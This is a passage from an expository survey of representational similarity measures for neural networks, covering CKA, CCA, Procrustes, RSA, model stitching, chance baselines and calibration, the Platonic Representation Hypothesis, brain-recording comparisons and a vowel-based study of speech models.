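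| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's random start and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT's random start and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning run | Unfamiliar data: misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Unfamiliar data: antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
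| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Unfamiliar data: numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network's random start | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The last cell is empty because the image layers had more units than there were inputs, the situation in which CCA carries no information.

The third row comes from 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one task with different random seeds. The copies performed about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. The similarity scores partly predicted these differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed the scores only on familiar data. This result also corrects the first check, because some differences between random starts are real and a score should reflect them. The choice of layer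 mattered a great deal. In their layer-by-layer results, all three scores reached about 0.65 at layer 7, but at the last layer CKA fell to 0.19 while projection-weighted CCA stayed at 0.57.

When the networks also differed in their pretraining, the scores correlated only weakly with accuracy on unfamiliar data. The correlation was also weak for image networks tested on corrupted images. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less in these cases, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

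Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes distance, an old method that recent work had mostly overlooked, was the most consistent of the three. But its lead was small. Its average correlation over the language tests was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. A difference in accuracy is also a crude measure of function, because two networks can both be right 90% of the time and fail on different inputs.

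### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), extended the approach to 24 scores, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use predictions. One correlates similarity with differences in accuracy, as before, and the other correlates it with disagreement on individual inputs. Islam and colleagues later tested their neighbour-based alternative to CKA on this benchmark.

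The other four tests use representations that should differ by design. The first of these uses networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. In the second, some networks train on data with a planted shortcut, an artificial feature that reveals the label, and others train on data where that feature is useless. In the third, the networks differ in how much their training data included altered copies of the inputs. A score does well on these three tests if it rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity between two layers of a network declines with the number of layers between them.

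No score did well on every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was always in the top half.

Individual results vary even more. CKA scored 1.00 (perfect separation) at distinguishing image networks by how much they relied on the shortcut, but 0.38 for BERT models. The best measures for BERT, all based on neighbours, reached 0.64. Among BERT models that differed only in random seed, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. So even for the same networks, whether CKA tracks function can depend on which reasonable definition of function is used.

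Klabunde and colleagues advise choosing a score by how well it did on the test closest to the question being asked. They also acknowledge a weakness in the tests that group networks by training conditions. Those conditions don't fully determine what a network learns, so two networks from different groups might work in the same way. The benchmark covers only the last hidden layer, except in the test that compares layers.

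### What representations and outputs reveal about each other

A better score could improve on these results, but there are some questions that no score computed only from representations can answer. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that no such score can determine whether training on one task would change a network in the same way as training on another.

The proof concerns a network's output layer. A training example changes this layer's weights in proportion to the product of two lists, the activations a that enter the layer and the errors e (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). The overlap between the updates from two examples is therefore (a·a′) × (e·e′). Suppose two tasks use the same network and the same photographs, but one is to label each photograph "cat" or "dog" and the other is to label it "indoors" or "outdoors". Each task produces errors only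 for its own labels, so e·e′ between tasks is always zero and the updates are perpendicular. The activations are identical, so a score computed only from activations cannot distinguish the two tasks.

Sweeney also tested this on a language model by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the word that stood for each answer. Selection by activations picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors succeeded 66.7% of the time. The theorem covers only the output layer and one kind of transfer. Scores based on activations remained competitive when the tasks came from naturally different kinds of text.

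The reverse question is whether networks with similar outputs must have similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a family of models that includes most language models. These models score each possible answer by taking the inner product of the last layer's activations and a vector for that answer, then convert the scores, called logits, into probabilities. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their activations and answer vectors use all the available dimensions, then their last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

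In practice, two models' outputs are close but never identical, and the result then depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each answer by its probability. If one model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the KL divergence for a two-answer question is only about 0.000006, but the gap between the two answers' logits differs by 6.9 between the models. Models can therefore be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map aligns their representations.

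Closeness in the logits themselves does give a guarantee:

mean CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m × μ)

Here d² is the average squared distance between the two models' centred logits, m is the number of units in the last layer, and μ is the smallest variance of one model's logits among the m directions in which they vary. With d² = 1, m = 50 and μ = 0.2, the correlation must be at least 0.9. If one direction has very little variance, μ is tiny and the guarantee disappears. Nielsen and colleagues also derive a bound that starts from KL divergence, but it multiplies the divergence by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability either model assigns to any answer. For τ = 0.00001 that factor is about 53 million, which makes the bound useless in practice.

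The difference appears when a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise both the species and an attribute, such as crest colour, in artificial bird images. They then trained students on the teachers' outputs for the species.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
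| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Students trained on logits (two versions) | 92% | 72–75% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at naming species, but a probe could hardly read the attributes from it (chance is 3%). The theory covers only the last layer and requires more possible answers than units, which is normal for language models but not for many image classifiers. The experiments did not include language models.

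### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers cut two trained networks at a layer and feed the output of network A's front half into network B's back half through a small linear layer, the stitch. They train only the stitch. If the combined network is about as accurate as B was on its own, they call the two representations compatible. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and it became popular as an alternative to scores such as CKA.

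Stitching handles the low-variance example well. A stitch can undo any stretching of the axes but can't restore a missing label, so accuracy would fall to chance. Stitching in one direction is not enough to show that two representations are functionally similar, because a front half with extra information can supply a back half that needs less. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* formally derives that two representations are functionally similar for a task only if there is a good stitch from each to the other.

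Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched together successfully without having captured similar information. Many researchers had taken successful stitching to mean that the information was similar. They trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. Then they joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the stitch to send each colour to a particular digit. The digit network was 99% accurate on its own task. The stitched network was 100% accurate on the colour patches, wherever they cut the networks, although it had never received an image of a digit.

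The colour network had sorted its inputs into ten tight clusters, and the digit network's back half normally received ten clusters, so a linear map only had to move each cluster to the right place. Smith and colleagues confirmed that clusters are enough by leaving out the front network. They generated random vectors around random centres, one centre per class, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the next and 100% at all later ones, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. In a similar experiment with digits, accuracy dropped as they spread the clusters out. They also joined a photograph network to one that recognises birdsong, and at the last cut the combined network reached 88% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's own 78%.

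One objection is that these experiments depart from the usual procedure by training the stitch on a task the back network never learned. Smith and colleagues did this so that no relevant information could leak through the front half. They also ran the usual procedure, on digits whose background colour always matched the digit. A network that had learned to use only colour was fully compatible with one that used only shape. Failed stitches are also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good linear map.

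Researchers have proposed stricter versions of stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the stitch to reproduce B's activations at the cut instead of the correct labels. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, object that this can be too strict, since it penalises mismatches that B's later layers ignore. Their method also tests what each network disregards. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's front half responds almost exactly as it did to the image. They then train the stitch on these synthetic inputs to match B's response to them, and test it on normal images. If A and B rely on different cues, B responds differently to the synthetic inputs than to the original images, and the stitch learns the wrong map.

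Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this reduces the failures Smith and colleagues found. Their results also suggest that networks trained to resist adversarial images (ones altered to cause mistakes) are less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had concluded. So far the evidence comes from one small architecture and low-resolution images.

### Representation and function as separate targets

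Users of CKA or RSA can reply to all these tests that the scores were never meant to measure function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give this reply a mathematical basis in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They study a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. As in the early argument for CCA, the second matrix can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, so many different representations give the same output. They describe every optimal solution of such a network and pick one whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. They also reshape a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier's activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

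As networks moved at random through equivalent solutions, their RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. The scores were stable only for two types of solution, those that minimise the size of the weights and those that jointly minimise the size of the hidden activations and output weights. In both, the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into one of these types, but good accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Ordinary training often favours small weights, which may explain why similarity scores track behaviour as often as they do.

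Representations are worth measuring for their own sake. A researcher who wants to reuse a probe on a second network needs to know whether both networks' activations are arranged the same way, and the bird students show that matching answers don't guarantee this. Ding and colleagues add that any small set of behavioural tests may miss differences that a comparison of representations would detect.

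The reply does not justify concluding that networks do the same thing because their representations are similar. That conclusion needs evidence about the behaviour in question, which is sometimes available. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds consistent trends between CKA and how language models behave when they interact, across four versions of the score. But a trend among existing models may not hold once someone optimises for the score. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs.

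## Why larger models looked more alike than they were

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know real objects only by their shadows. According to the hypothesis, pictures and texts are like shadows of the same world, and models trained on either represent that world more similarly as they improve. If so, text should help to train image models, and larger models should make fewer false statements.

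Testing the hypothesis means comparing models of very different sizes, but some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They grouped 78 image models by how well each did on new visual tasks, and found that the models' neighbours for each photograph overlapped more in the better groups. They then compared language models with image models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched an image model's neighbours for the pictures. More detailed captions raised the score further.

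They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In such a network, the inner product of two observations' representations approaches the logarithm of how much more often the observations occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. If pictures and words both record every event without loss, these statistics are the same for both, so an image model and a language model end up with the same inner products.

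Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. They also leave open how to interpret their highest score between language and image models, which was 0.16 out of a possible 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the mathematical argument implies all distances between inputs will agree, but the nearest-neighbour score only tests which inputs are closest. CKA seemed to fill this gap, because it includes every pair of inputs and also rose with model size.

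### Width and the chance baseline

Gröger and colleagues found that CKA can rise with size between completely unrelated representations. Its chance baseline depends on the number of units.

We can derive the baseline from two tables, X and Y, filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Each table has n inputs and d units. CKA compares XXᵀ and YYᵀ cell by cell. Each diagonal cell is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Every other cell is a sum of d products with random signs, so it averages zero and its size is typically about √d.

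In the numerator, the n diagonal cells contribute about d² each, while the contributions of the other cells cancel on average. That gives nd². In the denominator, the squares of the diagonal cells add up to nd² and the squares of the other cells to about n²d. So

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

All of this apparent similarity comes from the diagonals of the two tables, where each entry is an input's similarity to itself. Unrelated data score 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Gröger and colleagues show that width also inflates the score when two representations share something. In one of their constructions, the true CKA is 0.25 when half of each unit's variance is shared, but for a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

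Real representations are less affected than this formula suggests, because their activations vary mostly along a few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average over all ways of mismatching the inputs:

average CKA = √(PR of X × PR of Y) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension from the subset-translation theorem. For 1,024 inputs and two layers with a participation ratio of 25, the baseline is only 0.024. Random Gaussian data with 4,096 units would score 0.80. The size of the bias therefore depends on the particular layers, and the number of units alone does not determine it.

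The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much simpler baseline. If the representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the other network's list. With k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width. This partly answers the question about the score of 0.16, which is far from perfect agreement but about 16 times the chance level.

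Because the diagonal inflates CKA, one remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves the diagonal out and makes small corrections for centring. Its average over mismatched inputs is exactly zero, and individual scores can be slightly negative. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, note that Kornblith and colleagues added this version to an update of their 2019 paper, but that later papers still used the ordinary, biased version.

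### The best match over many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of an image model, so researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. If the scores were independent and followed the same bell curve, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Deeper models would then appear more similar simply because they have more pairs of layers to choose from.

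Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect of depth is smaller. But depth still adds to the effect of width, because the search can select the layers with the highest chance baselines. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect of depth with artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than with two.

### Calibration by shuffling

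Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly for each comparison. For a single pair of layers, it has four steps:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing, so that each picture goes with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
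4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

The calibrated score has the same form as a ratio score for explanations, with the threshold τ as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. Suppose a pair of narrow layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a pair of wide layers has a CKA of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.89. The calibrated scores are 0.20 for the narrow pair and 0.09 for the wide pair, which reverses their order.

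Shuffling changes only the pairing and leaves the width, the effective dimension and any outliers as they were, so the method needs no formula for the baseline and works with any score. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

When the reported number is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. For each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues apply the same permutation to all layers of one model, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep only the highest. They take the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each layer pair before choosing the highest score does not solve the problem, because the result still rose with depth in their artificial models.

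### The re-analysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and image models with 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models, for a total of 204 model pairs. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the best match over layers. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability before and after calibration.

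| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlations for CKA and Procrustes fell by about half or more, while those for the nearest-neighbour score hardly changed. A correlation of 0.45 across only 12 language models is weak evidence of a trend. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance with both kinds of score, so language and image models do have something in common, but little evidence remained that their overall geometry becomes more alike as models improve.

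Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two networks with the same distances between all inputs must also have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can have different distances. Comparing language models with video models gave the same pattern, although the trend in shared neighbours appeared only for the larger video models.

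They also conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. This is less certain because it rests on CKA scores computed with a very narrow RBF kernel, which were close to 1 before calibration and about 0 afterwards. With such a kernel, nearly every input resembles only itself, so both models' similarity tables are almost entirely diagonal and contain little information about distances to compare.

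### Objections to the local interpretation

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the contrast between neighbour scores and CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour scores are local and depend only on which inputs are near each other, while CKA is global and depends on the actual geometry. To separate these differences, the paper uses minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, so it covers the whole data set but records only which inputs are linked. After calibration, the overlap between two models' trees also grew with model capacity, while distances converged less. This would mean that global structure does converge if one ignores exact distances.

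*From Plato to Aristotle* casts doubt on that conclusion. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of language and image models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared. In nearly all pairs, the trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the paper could not establish that the number of these other shared links grew with model size.

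The same paper, from October 2026, raises a more serious problem with the re-analysis. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the layer pair with the highest chance baseline, which may not be the pair with the best match. Suppose a small model's best CKA with an image model is 0.30 and a large model's is 0.35, and both come from layers with low baselines. If the highest baseline across all layer pairs is 0.10 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13. The larger model now looks less similar to the image model because another of its layers has a high effective dimension.

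The researchers tested this on four families of language models. The numbers below are rank correlations between CKA and model size within each family, averaged over image models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

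The calibration still works as a significance test, because it limits how often unrelated models appear similar. It can mislead when researchers treat the calibrated maximum as a measure of two models' similarity and compare it across sizes. But the objection has weaknesses too. Two of the families have only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which the researchers had not predicted.

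The two papers also report different results for debiased CKA. Its baseline is already zero, and with 1,024 inputs its typical chance fluctuation is only about 0.0014, so calibration should have little effect. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that calibration changed the trends by no more than 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. One paper measures trends within families and the other across all pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

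CKA and the nearest-neighbour score can differ when two models agree on the order of all distances but stretch them differently, for instance by compressing the long ones. Any such distortion lowers CKA but leaves every neighbour list intact. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that this happens between two idealised learners with different training objectives, but it does not seem to explain the differences between real language and image models. After the researchers fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, allowing any other increasing curve explained at most about another 0.1% of the mismatch. The remaining mismatch came mostly from the models ordering the distances differently.

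Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on choices made before scoring. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and then scaled each row to length 1. With both steps, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The number of inputs also matters. With k fixed at 10, the median nearest-neighbour score between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 when the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The score expected by chance fell even faster, so the median rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. Keeping k fixed tests finer distinctions as the set grows. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, scores stayed nearly the same.

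The evidence for growing agreement is therefore stronger for neighbours than for distances. But the evidence on neighbours holds under particular settings and comes from language models released in 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones.

### Noise in the training data

Larger models usually train on more data, and sometimes on cleaner data, which may itself make them more alike. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two linear networks learn the same rule from separate noisy data sets. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For α above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

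S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

With equal amounts of signal and noise (S = 1), the correlation is 0.09 at α = 1.1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 5. Cleaner data always make the networks more similar, but more data can make them less similar, because the correlation drops to zero as α approaches 1 from either side. At α = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise.

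Umar and Laio used a measure based on neighbours, so their result is directly relevant to the kind of convergence that survived calibration. They found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification data, with wrong labels as the noise. Networks that did better on new data were not always more alike. This weakens the argument that rising similarity indicates a better model of reality, though nobody has measured how much of the trend in large language models is due to the quality or quantity of data.

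### Brain recordings

The chance baseline is an even bigger problem in neuroscience, where researchers often have thousands of measurements per image but only a few hundred images. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who looked at 720 kinds of object. They also used recordings of the magnetic fields around the head from a similar experiment with 1,854 kinds of object.

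Biased CKA was clearly positive for both types of recording. But when Murphy and colleagues shuffled the brain data, so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, the score fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was small but positive for the scans and still zero for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas match the early layers of a network and later areas match later layers.

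Biased CKA can even distort a comparison between brain areas. When the two tables have different widths d₁ and d₂, the baseline for random Gaussian data becomes

√(d₁/(n + d₁) × d₂/(n + d₂))

The primary visual cortex had 997 measuring points on average, and an area on the left side of the brain that responds to faces had 112. If the data from both areas were only noise, the visual cortex would score about twice as high as the face area against the same network layer. Murphy and colleagues add that some researchers have trained networks to increase their CKA with brain data, without specifying that they used the debiased version. Such training could reward a network partly for properties that raise the score expected by chance.

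### Too few units

Brain recordings can also make CKA too low. Experimenters record only a small sample of neurons, so the inner products they compute are estimates of those for the whole population. The errors in two separate samples are unrelated, so they cancel in the numerator of CKA, but they increase the size of both tables of inner products and hence the denominator.

A calculation like the one for the chance baseline shows how large the effect is. Suppose the activations of a large network vary equally along D directions, and each unit responds to a random mixture of them. Take two separate random samples of p units from this same network and compare them on a very large number of inputs. The score ought to be 1, but it is about

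p / (p + D + 1)

With D = 50, samples of 50 units score 0.50 and samples of 500 units score 0.91. Leaving out the diagonal doesn't help, because the errors affect every cell. Shuffling doesn't help either, because it only estimates the score expected by chance, not the highest score possible with a perfect match.

Chun and others published an estimator in 2025 for sparse samples of both inputs and units, but it is not a general replacement for debiased CKA. When Gröger and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known shared signal, its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above the debiased and calibrated scores. Researchers who can record every unit of an artificial network don't need to correct for missing units. With brain data, they can at least estimate the highest attainable score by randomly splitting the recorded neurons into two halves and comparing them.

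## The choice of inputs can decide which model wins

Shuffling the rows estimates the score two unrelated representations would get on a given set of inputs, but it doesn't show whether a different set would change the conclusion. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of inputs matters by comparing speech models on vowels, whose acoustic arrangement they could work out without using any of the models.

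### Why no invariance can help

A row of a representation can be an average over many inputs instead of a single input, as it is in neuroscience and whenever researchers compare categories such as "dog" and "car". The researcher then has to decide which inputs to include and how to group them before there is a table to score.

Both decisions act on the rows of the activation matrix X, whereas invariances concern its columns. Suppose X has one row per recording, and a matrix P averages the recordings in each chosen category, so that PX has one row per category. If Q is a rotation of the activations, then P(XQ) = (PX)Q. A rotation-invariant score is therefore unaffected by Q for every P, but its invariance doesn't limit how much it changes when P changes. The same argument applies to scaling and to invertible linear maps.

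Vowels make a good example. The vocal tract amplifies certain frequencies of the voice, and phoneticians call these resonances formants. The lowest, F1, rises as the tongue moves down, and the second, F2, rises as it moves forward. These are typical values for a male voice:

| Vowel | F1 (Hz) | F2 (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| i, as in "see" | 240 | 2,400 |
| e, roughly as in "say" | 390 | 2,300 |
| ɛ, as in "bed" | 610 | 1,900 |
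| a, as in Spanish "casa" | 850 | 1,610 |
| o, roughly as in "go" | 360 | 640 |
| u, as in "soon" | 250 | 595 |

Suppose one system records only F1 and another only F2, so they have no feature in common. Among the first four vowels, F2 falls as F1 rises, and the six distances between vowels rank in almost the same order in both systems, so RSA is 0.94. If we replace ɛ and a with o and u, RSA drops to −0.37, although neither system has changed.

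### A geometry known in advance

Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings of people reading aloud in 15 languages, which have from five vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). They located each vowel with an automatic aligner and estimated its F1 and F2 with standard phonetics software. They then converted these frequencies to a scale closer to human hearing, took the median position of each category, and used the distances between these positions as the reference. For each model, they averaged the activations within each vowel category and used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the reference distances.

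| Representations | Number | Median RSA with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | – | 0.99997 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 |
| Spectral features, computed without training | 3 | 0.854 |
| Neural networks that compress audio | 4 | 0.842 |
| The first four formants | 1 | 0.757 |
| Untrained networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 |
| An image model, given pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.330 |

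The image model counts twice because the researchers ran it at two frame rates.

A score of 0.900 is hard to interpret by itself, but two of the controls give it a scale. The scale runs from the score of untrained networks to that of an exact match, a range of 0.498. The pre-trained models lead the spectral features by 0.047, or 9.4% of that range. Khaous and Wisniewski could then ask whether an unreported choice in the analysis changes the result by more than this lead.

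### Which vowels, and how many

To test the effect of the choice of categories, they compared a pre-trained model, HuBERT-large, with spectral features, 40 numbers that summarise the frequencies in a short stretch of sound. In English the gap between the two was 0.0545. They then drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes and recomputed the gap for each set.

| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation between sets |
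|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

If two analysts each picked five vowels, the gaps they reported between HuBERT-large and the spectral features would differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changes the average gap by only 0.005. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the spectral features would beat HuBERT-large in about 35% of five-vowel sets and about 6% of 15-vowel sets.

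The number of vowels hardly affects the average result, but it strongly affects how much a single analysis can differ from that average. Some of the drop in variation with larger sets is unavoidable, because two random sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share about 14.

Random sets may include combinations that no phonetician would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets that were about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the gap. They also could not find a simple description of a set that predicted its effect. Four statistics on how a set covers the acoustic plane explained about 10% of the variation.

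Merging sound categories can also narrow the gaps between representations. When the researchers merged the 28 English categories into 12, scores rose by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong pre-trained model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Both groupings are defensible, since one follows the aligner's sound categories and the other follows a standard scheme for comparing English accents.

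The rule for which recordings to include can also change a comparison. Phoneticians often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to estimate. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the rule would change the gap between models most in languages where it removed some vowels much more than others. The correlation was only 0.12, so checking which vowels the filter removed was no substitute for rerunning the comparison.

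### RSA, CKA and Procrustes on the same question

The choice of similarity score made less difference on the vowel data than one might expect, given how much of the debate about these scores is over which one to use. The table shows the lead of the eight pre-trained models over the three spectral features, with Procrustes converted to a similarity.

| Score | Untrained networks | Lead of pre-trained models | Lead as share of the interval |
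|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.502 | 0.047 | 9.4% |
| Linear CKA | 0.667 | 0.029 | 8.7% |
| Procrustes | 0.826 | 0.012 | 6.7% |

The raw leads differ by a factor of four, mostly because the scores have different floors. As shares of each score's interval, the leads are similar, and their margins of error overlap widely. The three scores also rank the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But much of this agreement comes from easy cases, such as placing trained models above untrained ones. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the correlations fall to between 0.78 and 0.91.

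### Rankings of models and rankings of languages

A ranking can stay the same even when the gaps between the scores change. The next table gives the rank correlation in English between two rankings of the same representations that differ in either the vowels or the score used.

| What changes | All 27 representations | Without untrained networks and image model |
|---|---|---|
| Which 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
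| Which 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA replaced by Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Which 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 vowels, a typical number for the languages in the study, the ranking of models is fairly stable, and changing the vowels affects it less than changing the score. The size of the lead is less stable. It differs by 0.053 between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 14-vowel sets, which is about as large as the lead itself. The paper's title says that what one compares matters more than how one compares it. This is therefore true of the size of differences, but it is true of rankings only for small vowel inventories.

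With five vowels, even the ranking is unreliable. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, and a rank correlation over ten items can change only in steps of 0.012. The gap of 0.0545 is less than five steps.

Rankings of languages are much less stable. Khaous and Wisniewski ordered the 15 languages by how well the representations matched the reference. When they replaced Euclidean with cosine distance on the reference side, the correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.43, with a margin of error that included zero. When they changed the minimum vowel length, it was 0.79. When they instead ordered the languages by the lead of a pre-trained model over spectral features, either change reduced the correlation to about 0.5. They conclude that the data do not settle comparisons between languages. Claims that a multilingual model represents a language with little training data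 as well as it represents others depend on such comparisons.

### Images with a planted shortcut

The vowel study shows that the choice of inputs can change the size of a difference between models. In vision, poorly chosen inputs can make two systems look alike when they use different features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with networks that recognise images by a single pixel.

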